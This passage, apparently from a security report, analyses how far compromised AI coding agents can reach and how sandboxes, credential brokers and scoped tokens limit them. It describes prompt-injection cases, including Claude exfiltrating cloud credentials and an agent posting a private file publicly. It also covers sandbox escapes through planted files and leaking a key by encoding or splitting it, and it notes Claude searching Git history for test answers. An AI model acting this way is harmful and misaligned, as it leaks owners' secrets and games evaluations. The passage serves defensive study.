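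An attacker can also keep using a copied key after someone stops the agent, until the key's owner revokes it or it expires. GitGuardian found in January 2026 that 64% of the leaked secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked.

### Expected loss and the worst case

Expected loss combines reach with probability:

expected loss = p × L

Here p is the probability that someone compromises the agent during a stated period, and L is the total loss across everything the agent can reach. Taipale and Lainio (2026) use a formula of this kind for credentials in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*. They weight each service by its importance and suggest setting the period to the time needed to detect a compromise or replace a credential.

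Suppose the laptop's owner would lose $1,000 for each of the 12 repositories, $10,000 for the file store, $50,000 for the database and $40,000 for the backups, and nothing for the other nodes in themselves. Then L is $112,000. With a 2% chance of compromise in a year, the expected loss is $2,240 a year.

The weights reverse the ranking of the two main cuts. Removing the token cuts off 14 nodes but leaves $100,000 at risk, while removing the cloud key cuts off only two nodes but leaves $72,000 at risk. Removing the key and disconnecting the pipeline leaves $12,000 at risk, an expected loss of $240 a year if the annual chance of compromise, p, is 2%. As long as the cuts don't change p, it multiplies every option equally and doesn't affect the ranking. A developer who doesn't know whether p is 2% or 0.2% can therefore still work out which edge to remove first, but needs p to decide how much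 effort the removal is worth.

The simplest method for several agents is to add up p × L for each. If two agents each have a 2% chance of compromise and both reach the $50,000 database, the sum is $2,000. This is too high, because the database can be lost only once. If the compromises are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%, and the expected loss is $1,980. If an attack text that compromises one agent always compromises the other, the expected loss is $1,000. Taipale and Lainio show that the sum is never too low, however the compromises are related.

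Planners should use the worst case instead of the average when they have no credible value for p. Taipale and Lainio assume their probabilities rather than estimating them, and injection benchmarks don't provide them either. The worst case is also the better guide when the owner could not survive the loss. A large company can absorb a $112,000 loss and plan by averages, but the same loss may put a freelance developer out of business.

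Anthropic likewise splits the risk of its own deployments into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing. In April 2026 it held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the possible damage too great. That decision is closer to worst-case reasoning than to averaging, although Anthropic expects to release similarly capable models as defences improve.

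### Read-only access that exposes a key

Read-only access allows more than disclosure when the files include credentials, because anyone who can read a key can use it. If the laptop's agent could read every file and write none, it could still read the cloud key, which may allow anyone who holds it to delete the database. The graph shows this risk as long as the key is a node with edges of its own, but a permission list with only the entry "files: read" does not.

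Anthropic's testers got a colleague to paste a prompt that told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

Ordinary machines hold many such files. GitGuardian analysed 6,943 machines infected in a software supply-chain attack called Shai-Hulud 2 and found 33,185 different secrets on them, with more than 10 on 44% of the machines. These figures may not be typical of people's laptops, since 59% of the machines were servers that build and test software.

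An attacker may not need to steal a credential. In July 2026 the security company Noma Labs showed that an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which could read private repositories and comment on public ones, would copy a private file into a public comment when a stranger asked it to in a message. No credential leaked, and the attack worked because the agent could both read private files and post publicly. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to connectors, notes that whoever manipulates an agent gains the combined abilities of all its loaded tools. Checking each tool separately would miss this kind of combination.

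### Files that a more privileged program runs later

A sandboxed agent can usually write inside its project folder. This may let it run code outside the sandbox, because many programs out there read project folders and run what they find. For example, an editor may start a task when a folder opens, and version-control tools run commands named in their settings.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven weaknesses of this general sort in four coding agents (Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity). In one, the agent altered a program file inside the project, and Cursor's Python extension later ran it outside the sandbox. The researchers conclude that the blast radius includes everything the agent can write that the host machine later trusts. The developers have fixed five of the seven. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but downgraded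 them as difficult to exploit. The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells protection against such handoffs, but the fixes are fair evidence that the problems were real.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) tests eight attacks that plant a file for another program to run. All eight succeeded against a sandbox modelled on those that coding agents use. Commey's own prototype blocked three and held the other five for a person to review. He wrote both the attacks and the defence, and tested them on one small Python project. He concedes that his rules cover only the programs he knows about, and that no rule will catch a hostile change to a build file that the developer runs the next day.

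Suppose the developer in the laptop example puts the agent in a sandbox that hides the key and the token. The agent can now directly reach only three nodes: the working copy, the memory file and the internet. But the developer's editor runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. If the agent can plant something in the working copy that the editor will run, there is an edge from the working copy to the editor, and from there to the key and the token. The blast radius is then 22 nodes, the original 21 plus the editor.

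The attacker has to wait for the developer to open the project, which leaves some time for detection. Still, hiding a credential from the agent is weaker than removing it from the machine. If the developer had also deleted the cloud key and replaced the token with one that opens only the current repository, the route through the editor would lead to six nodes: the working copy, the memory file, the internet, the editor, the narrower token and one repository.

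### Secrets that remain in Git history

Git, the version-control program that most developers use, stores a snapshot of the project each time a developer commits (saves) a set of changes. If a developer commits a key by mistake and deletes it in the next commit, the key remains in the earlier snapshot, where anyone with a full copy of the repository can read it.

GitGuardian ran a controlled test of whether an agent would look for credentials in a code repository. Its researchers placed nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, some in configuration files, some in old commits and some on side branches (parallel versions of the project). The agent they tested was built on ARTEX, an open-source security-testing framework, and had no dedicated tool for finding secrets. Some prompts told the agent to look for exposed secrets, and others only asked it to assess the repository's security.

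Help Net Security reports that the agent found eight of the nine credentials in every run where it investigated. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt had not mentioned credentials, and it recovered a cloud key that had been deleted one commit after it was added. The model declined to use what it found, so the test measures only discovery.

GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it benefits from an alarming result. The score also leaves out runs where the agent did not investigate, and a security-testing agent has more reason to look for secrets than a coding agent doing another task. The basic finding is still plausible, because searching old commits takes only ordinary Git commands. Anthropic has seen Claude search Git history for the answers to a coding test without being asked to.

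Suppose an old commit in the example laptop's working copy contains a forgotten database password. Earlier, removing the cloud key and disconnecting the pipeline left 16 nodes within the agent's reach and no route to the database. The old password and the database it opens bring the count to 18. Deleting the password from the current files would leave the count at 18, but revoking it would lower the count because the copy in the old commit would no longer open anything.

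### Evidence that reach exceeds approval

Excessive permissions were common before agents began to use them. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Their developers had granted them 538,390 permissions in total, but an automated analysis found they needed 1,896. Some very broad grants inflate the total, but even the median application had nine permissions and needed one. The study did not look at agents, but it suggests that a cloud key found on a laptop will often give access to more than its owner remembers.

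Evidence about agents themselves comes mainly from surveys. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports an online survey, run from 26 May to 3 June 2026, of 1,000 full-time employees at American companies with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security, and half were developers or engineers. Respondents said that agents reach unapproved data at 41% of organisations and, across the survey, roughly twice as much data as anyone has approved. Among developers, 40% said they give agents access that continues after the task ends.

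1Password, which paid for the survey, sells tools for managing credentials. The answers are also employees' impressions, not measurements of systems, and 71% of respondents said their company cannot fully see which agents use credentials. People who can't see what their agents use may overestimate or underestimate the excess, so "roughly twice" is best read as a sign that the excess is common. The Cloud Security Alliance found a similar lack of visibility when it surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. More than two-thirds of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. Aembit, whose business is also controlling agents' access, paid for that survey and helped write the questions.

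## Confining files and programs

Deleting a key from the example laptop permanently removes its edge from the graph. Other edges have to stay because the developer still needs the files and programs they lead to. Confinement leaves those files and programs on the machine but stops the agent from reaching them. The main methods differ in which software blocks the agent's request and how much other software has to work correctly for the block to work.

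### Four strengths of confinement

The weakest boundary is a permission rule in the harness, such as a list of allowed or forbidden commands. In Claude Code, such rules apply to nearly every tool, but Anthropic notes that the harness decides from the command's text before the command runs. The rule therefore can't stop a permitted command from doing more than its name suggests. Lists of forbidden commands are particularly weak. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, one of which tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub by having a language model propose ways around each list and then running the proposals. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

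An operating-system sandbox enforces limits in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out every request to open a file, start a program or use the network. The limits apply to the sandboxed program and everything it starts. On macOS, Seatbelt checks each access against a profile of rules. On Linux, bubblewrap gives the program a private view of the machine that contains only the folders and connections its launcher put there. Landlock, another Linux mechanism, restricts a program to chosen folders and their contents. Commey notes that Landlock cannot make an exception for one file inside an allowed folder, so hiding a project's password file while opening the rest of the project requires another mechanism.

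Anthropic offers a standalone runtime that wraps a whole program in Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux and protects certain sensitive files from changes. On macOS, the protection extends to repositories that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the runtime lists the files to protect only at launch, so it doesn't protect any created later.

A container gives a program its own file system and list of processes, but a standard container still uses the host machine's kernel. In 2024, a flaw in runc, the software that starts containers on many systems, let a specially made container reach the host's files. gVisor reduces this risk by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. This second kernel handles most of the contained program's requests itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel.

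A virtual machine goes further and runs a complete guest operating system with its own kernel. The hypervisor, the software that shares the physical computer between guests, isolates each guest from the host.

| Boundary | What has to work correctly | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | The harness and its interpretation of each command | Everything the user's account can reach |
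| Seatbelt, bubblewrap or Landlock | The host's kernel and the sandbox's settings | The user's account, or the whole machine if the kernel itself has a flaw |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor and the host's settings around it | The host and, on a shared server, perhaps other customers' sessions |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and whatever the host shares with the guest | The host |

The software around these boundaries has flaws too. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest that pays for previously unknown vulnerabilities, researchers demonstrated some in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. According to Rashidi, the rules excluded jailbreaks alone and any attack that needed the agent to run without permission checks. Contestants had to cross a security boundary through ordinary use, such as having the agent open a repository.

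### Anthropic's three designs

On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container that uses gVisor. Because none of that code runs on the user's machine, most of Anthropic's security work before launch went into protecting its own infrastructure and isolating customers from one another. Claude has no lasting workspace, which limits the work it can do.

Claude Code runs on the developer's machine, and its sandbox confines shell commands with Seatbelt or bubblewrap. By default, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and can contact only sites the user has allowed. But it can read almost the whole computer, including credential files. If the owner of the example laptop turned on the sandbox with its default settings, a command could still read the cloud key.

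The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in file tools, connectors on the user's machine, and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments) all run outside it. If a developer tries to hide a file by adding it to the sandbox's own list of unreadable files, shell commands can't read it but the built-in reading tool still can. A permission rule against reading the file blocks both, because Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox's settings.

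Anthropic built Cowork for office workers, who may not be able to judge whether a shell command is safe, so it chose a boundary that did not depend on their approval. The original version ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine could access only the folder that the user had selected and a folder of Claude's settings, while credentials stayed outside it in the computer's password store. Cowork's mount modes limit what a compromised agent can do in a folder that is mounted, or made accessible inside the virtual machine. Read-only access is enough for a folder of source documents that the agent only has to summarise. Company administrators can also restrict which folders users may mount.

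### Where the agent loop runs

The agent loop is the part of the harness that sends text to the model and carries out the tool calls that come back. In Cowork's first version, the loop ran inside the virtual machine with everything else. No program outside could grant Claude an exception, so an injected instruction had no way to obtain one. Claude Code is weaker in this respect because its loop runs outside the sandbox and determines whether each command is sandboxed. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's approval can let a command run unsandboxed this way, although a strict setting turns these retries off.

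In Cowork's stronger arrangement, any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the whole product unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved local connectors out, partly because some need to work with programs on the host.

Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the code that Claude runs. This reasoning is convincing for shell commands but less so for the file tools. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that in local sessions, file reads, file writes and web fetches run directly on the user's device, under permission rules in the application. An error in those rules could expose the user's other files even if the virtual machine worked perfectly. The benefit is that only shell commands stop when the virtual machine fails.

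For unattended work, Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its standalone runtime, and says that sandboxing shell commands alone is not enough. The same boundary then confines file tools, connectors and hooks as well as shell commands. The agent can still damage any project folder that the user has mounted as writable.

### Project settings that ran before the user trusted the folder

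How well confinement works also depends on when it starts. Claude Code used to read project settings during startup, before it asked whether the developer trusted the folder. If a developer downloaded a stranger's repository to review a proposed change, and the repository's Claude Code settings file defined a hook, the hook ran before the developer had agreed to anything.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a folder's configuration take effect before the user had accepted the folder. It fixed each one by making the software wait for that acceptance before reading or running anything the folder configures. Rashidi describes two published vulnerabilities that fit this pattern: Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user accepted the folder, and a flaw that exposed users' Anthropic keys lasted until version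 2.0.65.

Both flaws could be exploited only if the developer opened an untrusted folder, as developers do when they review other people's code. Anthropic now recommends treating a project's configuration like a request from the internet.

A repository's settings could also weaken the sandbox after startup. Before Claude Code version 2.1.285, they could turn unsandboxed retries back on even if the user had turned them off in their own settings. By October 2026, Anthropic had stopped repositories from overriding that choice. When an administrator has disabled the retries, Claude Code now also ignores other repository settings that would loosen the sandbox.

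### Changes since May 2026, and a comparison with Codex

Of the three designs Anthropic described in May 2026, Cowork has changed the most since then. In July, TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reported that sessions would run in the cloud by default, with local sessions still available. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says that new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run only in the cloud since 6 October. Existing local tasks can continue, as can local sessions in companies that already had the desktop version.

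In a cloud session, the agent loop and the code it runs share a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, which the service destroys when the session ends. This is closer to the claude.ai design than to the original Cowork. An escape from the sandbox would no longer put the attacker on the user's computer. The agent can still request local files through the desktop app, but only from folders the user has connected and while the app is open. The drawback is that Anthropic's servers process any local file the agent opens.

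The Claude Code sandbox has gained finer controls but remains off by default. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* advised users to block credential folders by listing them. The October documentation adds a single setting that hides home directories and mounted drives from sandboxed commands while leaving the project readable. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has set it to stop.

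OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, applies an operating-system sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode, whereas Claude Code relies only on permission rules by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes network access as off by default and the agent as usually limited to the current workspace. Both products use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, so the difference for most users is in the defaults. Codex also has a sandbox for native Windows, where Claude Code runs commands unconfined.

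Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that before Codex used bubblewrap on Linux, it combined Landlock with seccomp, a filter on the requests a program may make to the kernel. Landlock cannot exclude single files, which may be one reason for the change. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes a workspace writable but denies access to every password file of a certain type inside it, which Landlock alone could not enforce.

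### Checked names and the objects behind them

Many of the flaws in these products occur because a check approves a name and a later step uses that name to find an object, which may not be the intended one. The simplest case involves a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. A harness might approve a change to a project file called "settings" when that name is a link to a file in the user's home folder. In July 2026 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw of this kind in six coding assistants. Their approval dialogs showed the name of the link, so the assistant changed a different file from the one the user meant to approve.

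The obvious remedy is to follow links before checking, and Anthropic warns that Cowork's folder limits must work this way because otherwise a link inside a permitted folder can lead out of it. This order does not help if someone changes the link between the check and the use, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Rashidi sees the same pattern in the early loading of project settings, where the code could run before the trust check took effect.

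Commey finds the same gap in cases that don't involve links. A rule may permit a version-control command as read-only even though one of the command's options makes it write a file. A folder with a harmless-looking name may contain configuration that Git applies. An approval may name an operation without fixing the contents it applies to, so the agent can change them after the reviewer has agreed. Agents increase the risk because they can create the misleading names themselves and then ask to use them.

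### Zero-Trust Agent Cells

Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), a design Commey published in October 2026, puts the whole agent in a Seatbelt sandbox called a cell. The cell can load the agent's own software and send requests to a broker, a separate trusted process that reads and writes files, runs programs and makes network connections for the agent. The cell cannot read the project directly, open a network connection or start another program.

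The broker handles each request in six stages. Suppose the agent asks to read config.txt, which is really a link to the project's password file, .env.

1. **Authenticate.** The cell signs the request with its own key. The broker checks the signature, rejects requests more than 30 seconds old and refuses any it has already seen. This is necessary even on one machine, because every program that the user runs can contact the broker.
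2. **Resolve.** The broker follows the link and finds that the request concerns .env. It notes the file's inode, a number that identifies the file itself whatever name leads to it.
3. **Decide.** The broker looks up .env in its policy, which has 26 default rules. Reading a likely credential file requires approval.
4. **Gate.** The broker holds the request for a person, who sees that it would read .env. An approval covers this request from this cell on this file, works once and expires after ten minutes.
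5. **Execute.** The agent resubmits the approved request, and the broker resolves it again. The broker opens the path one folder at a time, refuses any link it meets and checks that the inode matches. If another file has taken the place of .env, the read fails.
6. **Record.** The broker signs a log entry before acting and another afterwards. Each entry includes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the one before it, so later alterations are detectable.

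When the agent asks to run a program, the broker starts it in a second sandbox built from the same rules. A Python script that tries to open .env therefore faces the same restriction as a direct request, but the script cannot ask for approval, so the attempt fails.

### How ZTAC performed

Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks, including the eight planted-file attacks described earlier. He used scripts because ZTAC is designed for cases where the attacker already controls the model, so he didn't need to test whether an injection would work. After each attack, the test program checked for actual harm, such as a fake password in a server's log or a changed file outside the project.

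He compared ZTAC with two simpler defences. The first was an allowlist of tools, paths and commands. The second added a sandbox around shell commands that let programs read anything but write only to the project and a temporary folder. With no defence, every attack succeeded.

| Type of attack | Number | Succeed against allowlist | Succeed against allowlist and command sandbox | Succeed against ZTAC | Held for review by ZTAC |
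|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Files that other tools run later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent process acting directly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

The two successful attacks sent a key to a permitted address, one by encoding it and the other by splitting it in two. ZTAC controls where data may go but cannot recognise every way of disguising it. Anthropic's Cowork leaked files in a similar way, by uploading them to Anthropic's own service, which was permitted.

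When Commey removed the cell and kept the broker, 12 attacks succeeded, because the agent could bypass the broker and read files or open connections itself. Removing the approval requirement let in 18 additional attacks, more than removing any other single defence. So the result depends heavily on the reviewer. The 14 held attacks count as contained only because nobody approved them, and if a careless reviewer had approved them all, as many as 16 of the 74 could have succeeded.

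The comparison somewhat favours ZTAC because eleven of the attacks forge requests or misuse approvals. The simpler defences fail to stop any of these because they don't check signatures and have no approval step. Without those eleven, the command sandbox fails to stop 45 of 63 attacks, and ZTAC still fails to stop 2. The command sandbox also only approximates real products. The current Claude Code sandbox, for example, stops commands from changing several editor and Git settings that Commey's version leaves open. These corrections narrow the gap, but closing it would take much larger ones.

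A more serious limitation, again, is that Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence. He included versions of 10 publicly disclosed incidents, which are harder to tailor to one's own system. All 10 succeeded against the allowlist and six against the command sandbox, while ZTAC blocked seven and held three. But he recreated how each incident worked and did not run the affected products. No independent team has yet attacked the prototype, and Commey says he kept finding new aliases as he extended his suite.

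While building the tests, he also found eight flaws in his own code, all of which he fixed. Seven were mismatches between a name and the object it referred to. In one, a reviewer approved reading a test certificate through a link, a script redirected the link to .env, and the approval still applied. The number of flaws in about 3,200 lines of trusted code, which he wrote while looking for this exact mistake, suggests that others remain. It also fits Anthropic's experience that custom components fail more often than established ones.

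The ZTAC prototype runs only on macOS, through a Seatbelt interface that Apple has deprecated. Commey has not built a Linux version, which would need a substitute for rules that Landlock cannot express. He has not connected ZTAC to an ordinary coding agent either, so nobody knows how well a model would work through the broker.

### What confinement costs

Whether a confined agent can still do its job is a common concern, and Commey's measurements suggest that it depends on how strict the confinement is. All 46 ordinary operations and all 7 longer workflows still ran to completion with the command sandbox, as they did with no defence. The sandbox also stopped 10 attacks that the allowlist had let through.

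ZTAC completed 43 of the 46 operations, with 8 requests for approval, but only 4 of the 7 workflows. One workflow failed because it used a form of Git commit that ZTAC deliberately refuses. The other two needed to create a virtual environment (a self-contained Python installation) and to run a build that starts other programs. Many build tools and test runners start other programs, so the prototype would be unusable for many real projects. Commey blocks programs from starting others because a leftover program could interfere with later requests. He thinks Linux could allow it safely, since Linux can guarantee that everything a request starts ends with it.

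The workflow figure is the better measure of usefulness, because one forbidden step can stop a whole task. If each operation had an independent 43/46 chance of working, a task of ten operations would finish about half the time. But failures cluster here too, so a developer whose project never starts other programs may hardly notice the restriction, while one whose build always starts them will be blocked on every build.

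Speed is a much smaller problem. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds through the broker, and running Python takes 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0. A model often needs seconds to write its next tool call, so few users would notice the delay. Rashidi cites a larger overhead for IsolateGPT, a research system that separates an assistant's third-party components, but it was below 30% on most of the queries tested.

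The main drawback of a sandbox in everyday use is that some tools do not work in it. Anthropic lists Docker, most database clients and, on macOS, Git connections that use SSH keys. The usual remedy is to run the affected commands outside the sandbox with the user's full access. This can undo the protection, because some of these commands take their instructions from a project file that Claude can edit before running them. Confinement that is too strict for the work therefore tends to lead to exceptions that weaken it.

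Giving the agent its own machine avoids some of these exceptions. In *Sandboxing coding agents*, Lee runs all of Claude Code in Docker Sandboxes, which provides a small virtual machine with its own copy of Docker. Each sandbox gets a separate copy of one repository. In his test, the agent edited a README, made a signed commit and proposed the change on GitHub in 30 seconds without asking for permission. A one-file edit is weak evidence about harder work. Lee admits that the setup is laborious, but he has to do most of it only once per project.

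## Limiting the authority that credentials give an agent

A sandbox controls what an agent does on the developer's machine, but not what a credential lets it do on someone else's. When the example laptop's agent pushes code, the code-hosting site checks the token sent with the request and has no information about the sandbox. A credential therefore has to be limited by choosing who holds it, what it permits and how long it works.

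### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so staff gave it permission to write anywhere in that folder. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered that file, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

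The user had no right to change that file, and the compiler had permission only so that it could record its statistics. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular write. Ambient authority causes this problem in general, because the operating system checks each request against everything the program is allowed to do.

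Tymshare first let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, the tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder had described. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. This capability would identify the file and authorise writing to it. A user who may not write to the billing file would not have a capability for that file to give the compiler.

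The laptop's agent is in much the same position as the compiler. Its push carries the developer's token whether the developer requested the push or text on a web page prompted it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that checks should establish whether the right person authorised the particular action, not just whether the agent holds a credential.

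Hardy's solution works less well for agents than for compilers. His compiler would have used the right authority if it had had a way to specify which one. A model following planted instructions will use whichever of its capabilities the attacker's request needs, so most of the protection comes from limiting which capabilities the agent receives.

### A valid token inside a perfect sandbox

Suppose the developer puts the laptop's agent in a flawless sandbox that hides the cloud key and blocks all traffic except to the code-hosting site. The agent keeps the push token because it needs to push code. It can still reach 18 of the original 21 nodes: the working copy, the memory file, the token, the 12 repositories, the deployment pipeline and, through the pipeline, the customer database and the file store. An attacker who controls the agent doesn't need to escape the sandbox, because the sandbox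 allows the agent to push code, including hostile code.

*Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, a blog post from the access-control company Permit.io, distinguishes host isolation from authority isolation. Host isolation limits what a process can do to the machine it runs on, while authority isolation limits what it can do through services that accept its credentials. The distinction is sound, but Permit.io sells authority isolation and gives no figures to support its prediction that most damaging incidents will look like authorised use.

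### Keeping the secret out of the model's context

Developers can separate an agent from a secret in three ways, from weakest to strongest: keeping the secret out of the model's context, keeping it out of the agent's process, or letting the agent choose only from fixed operations. To compare them, suppose the developer asks the agent how many errors a production service logged last night, and the agent needs the cloud key to find out.

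When nothing separates the agent from the key, the agent opens the file that contains the key, and the key becomes part of the model's input. It may then appear in a reply, a session log or a summary.

The harness can keep a cloud access key out of the model's context by putting it in an environment variable, a named value that a program inherits from whatever started it. The model writes a command, the cloud provider's command-line program reads the variable and signs the request, and only the result, such as an error count, comes back to the model. This prevents some accidents, such as the agent pasting the key into a bug report. But a compromised agent can still run a command that prints the variable, or use the key for anything it permits, such as deleting a database.

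Keys also get into the context without an attacker's help. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on a marketplace called SkillsMP and searched the text and code for signs of careless or hostile handling of credentials, which left 3,156 candidates.

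The researchers ran each candidate skill with Claude Code in a container containing fake credentials, marked so that any leak could be traced to the skill responsible. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times on material that contained a planted instruction. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

The sample contained 520 confirmed leaking skills (3.1%), with 1,708 separate issues. Of these skills, 437 leaked through carelessness and 83 were malicious. The 437 had 1,371 issues, of which 1,007 (73.5%) involved exposed output, mostly from debugging print statements that developers had never removed. Such a statement does little harm on a developer's own screen, but an agent's harness feeds a script's output to the model, so the printed key ends up in the context.

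The 3.1% is a share of published skills, so a skill that nobody installs counts as much as a popular one. The search also excluded 8,343 skills that contained none of its credential-related keywords, so it would have missed any leaks in them. Even so, the study is good evidence that hiding a key from the model fails easily when scripts in the same process can read the key.

### Keeping the secret out of the agent's process

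A broker outside the sandbox can hold the key instead. In the example, the agent sends the broker an unsigned request for the error count. The broker signs the request with the cloud key, forwards it and returns the answer. Printing every variable and reading every file in the sandbox would not reveal the key.

A compromised agent can still ask the broker to sign a different request. If the broker signs whatever it receives, the attacker can delete the database without seeing the key. But the attacker cannot take the key, so access ends when someone stops the agent or disconnects it from the broker. The broker can also keep a log that the agent cannot edit.

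GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how Agentic Workflows, a deployed service that runs agents automatically on repositories, keeps credentials away from the agent. The service is built on GitHub's older automation system, which stores secrets in variables and files that every process on the virtual machine can read. GitHub therefore runs the agent in its own container with no secrets in it. A proxy in another container holds the key for the model provider and forwards the agent's requests to the model. A separate gateway starts the connectors and holds their credentials.

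The agent still needs compilers and other tools from the virtual machine, so GitHub gives it a read-only view of the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. This avoids rebuilding the tools inside the container, but the agent could read any secret in a folder left uncovered.

Connectors are a good place to start using brokers because developers often write keys directly into connector settings. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 24,008 different secrets exposed in MCP configuration files.

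### Letting the agent choose only fixed operations

The broker can also build requests itself instead of accepting ones that the agent has written. For the error count, it might offer a single operation that takes a service name and a date. The broker checks that both are valid, builds the request, signs it and returns a number. A compromised agent can then learn error counts, but it cannot delete the database because no operation does that.

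The agent can still repeat a permitted operation thousands of times or combine several harmless operations into a harmful sequence. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of permitted actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. The broker's code also has to be correct, because if it checks a service name badly, the agent might be able to alter the request.

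GitHub uses a looser form of this design for changes to repositories. The agent can only stage its changes. After it exits, a series of checks discards types of operations that the workflow's author did not allow, enforces limits such as three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run, and removes unwanted content such as web addresses and secrets. A separate job with its own narrow permissions then makes the remaining changes, according to a GitHub overview of the service.

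The agent still writes the text of each comment, so it can include private data. In Noma Labs's attack of July 2026, an agent copied a private file into a public comment using an operation that the workflow allowed. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to a misconfigured workflow. A filter that looks for keys and links is unlikely to stop ordinary private text.

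Fixed operations work well for recurring jobs that vary little, but poorly for open-ended debugging, because somebody has to write each operation before the agent needs it. A developer could reasonably give the agent three or four fixed operations on production systems and let it write its own commands in the working copy.

### Scope, lifetime and binding

A credential's properties determine how much harm its misuse can do, whoever holds it. One property is scope, the set of resources and operations the credential covers. A narrow scope might allow reading but not writing, or access to one repository instead of 12. Many services offer only coarse choices of scope. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that API keys, the fixed strings that programs use to identify themselves to a service, give access to everything the service does.

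The post recommends building on OAuth, the standard that lets an application act on someone's account with a token instead of the person's password. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the application request more specific permission, such as a token for one payment of a stated amount rather than for payments in general.

A credential's lifetime is the time until it expires automatically. Many credentials have no expiry date and work until someone revokes them, which often doesn't happen. When GitGuardian retested leaked secrets it had confirmed as valid, 77% of those from 2025 still worked, as did 70% from 2024 and 66% from 2023. The share is only slightly lower for older leaks, apparently because owners who revoke a leaked secret tend to do so early.

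GitGuardian's two tests of the same set of secrets from 2022 support this reading. Nearly 70% worked in January 2025 and 64% worked a year later, so about one in twelve of the working secrets stopped working during the year. If that rate continued, half of the remaining secrets would still work in the early 2030s. These figures exclude the types of secret that GitGuardian cannot test automatically, which make up 46% of the critical secrets it finds. GitGuardian says that old secrets keep working because teams fear that replacing a key used by production systems will cause an outage.

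A leaked secret can also remain available after developers remove it from the original code. Chen and colleagues found 107 skills with credentials written into their code. After the original developers removed the credentials, more than 50 forks (independent copies of a repository) still contained them. An expiry date would make the copied credentials useless without anyone having to find them.

Binding ties a token to its holder, so that a thief who copies it cannot use it elsewhere. One method is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an addition to OAuth. The agent's software creates a public and a private cryptographic key, and the issuer links the token to the public key. For each request, the software uses the private key to sign a short statement of the request's type, address and time. The service rejects the token if the signature is missing or comes from the wrong key.

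DPoP gives little protection if the private key is stored in a file beside the token, since a thief would copy both. The key is safer in a broker or a security chip. Binding the token to a key also does not stop an attacker who stays in control of the agent, because the agent's requests then carry valid signatures.

### The theft of METR's key

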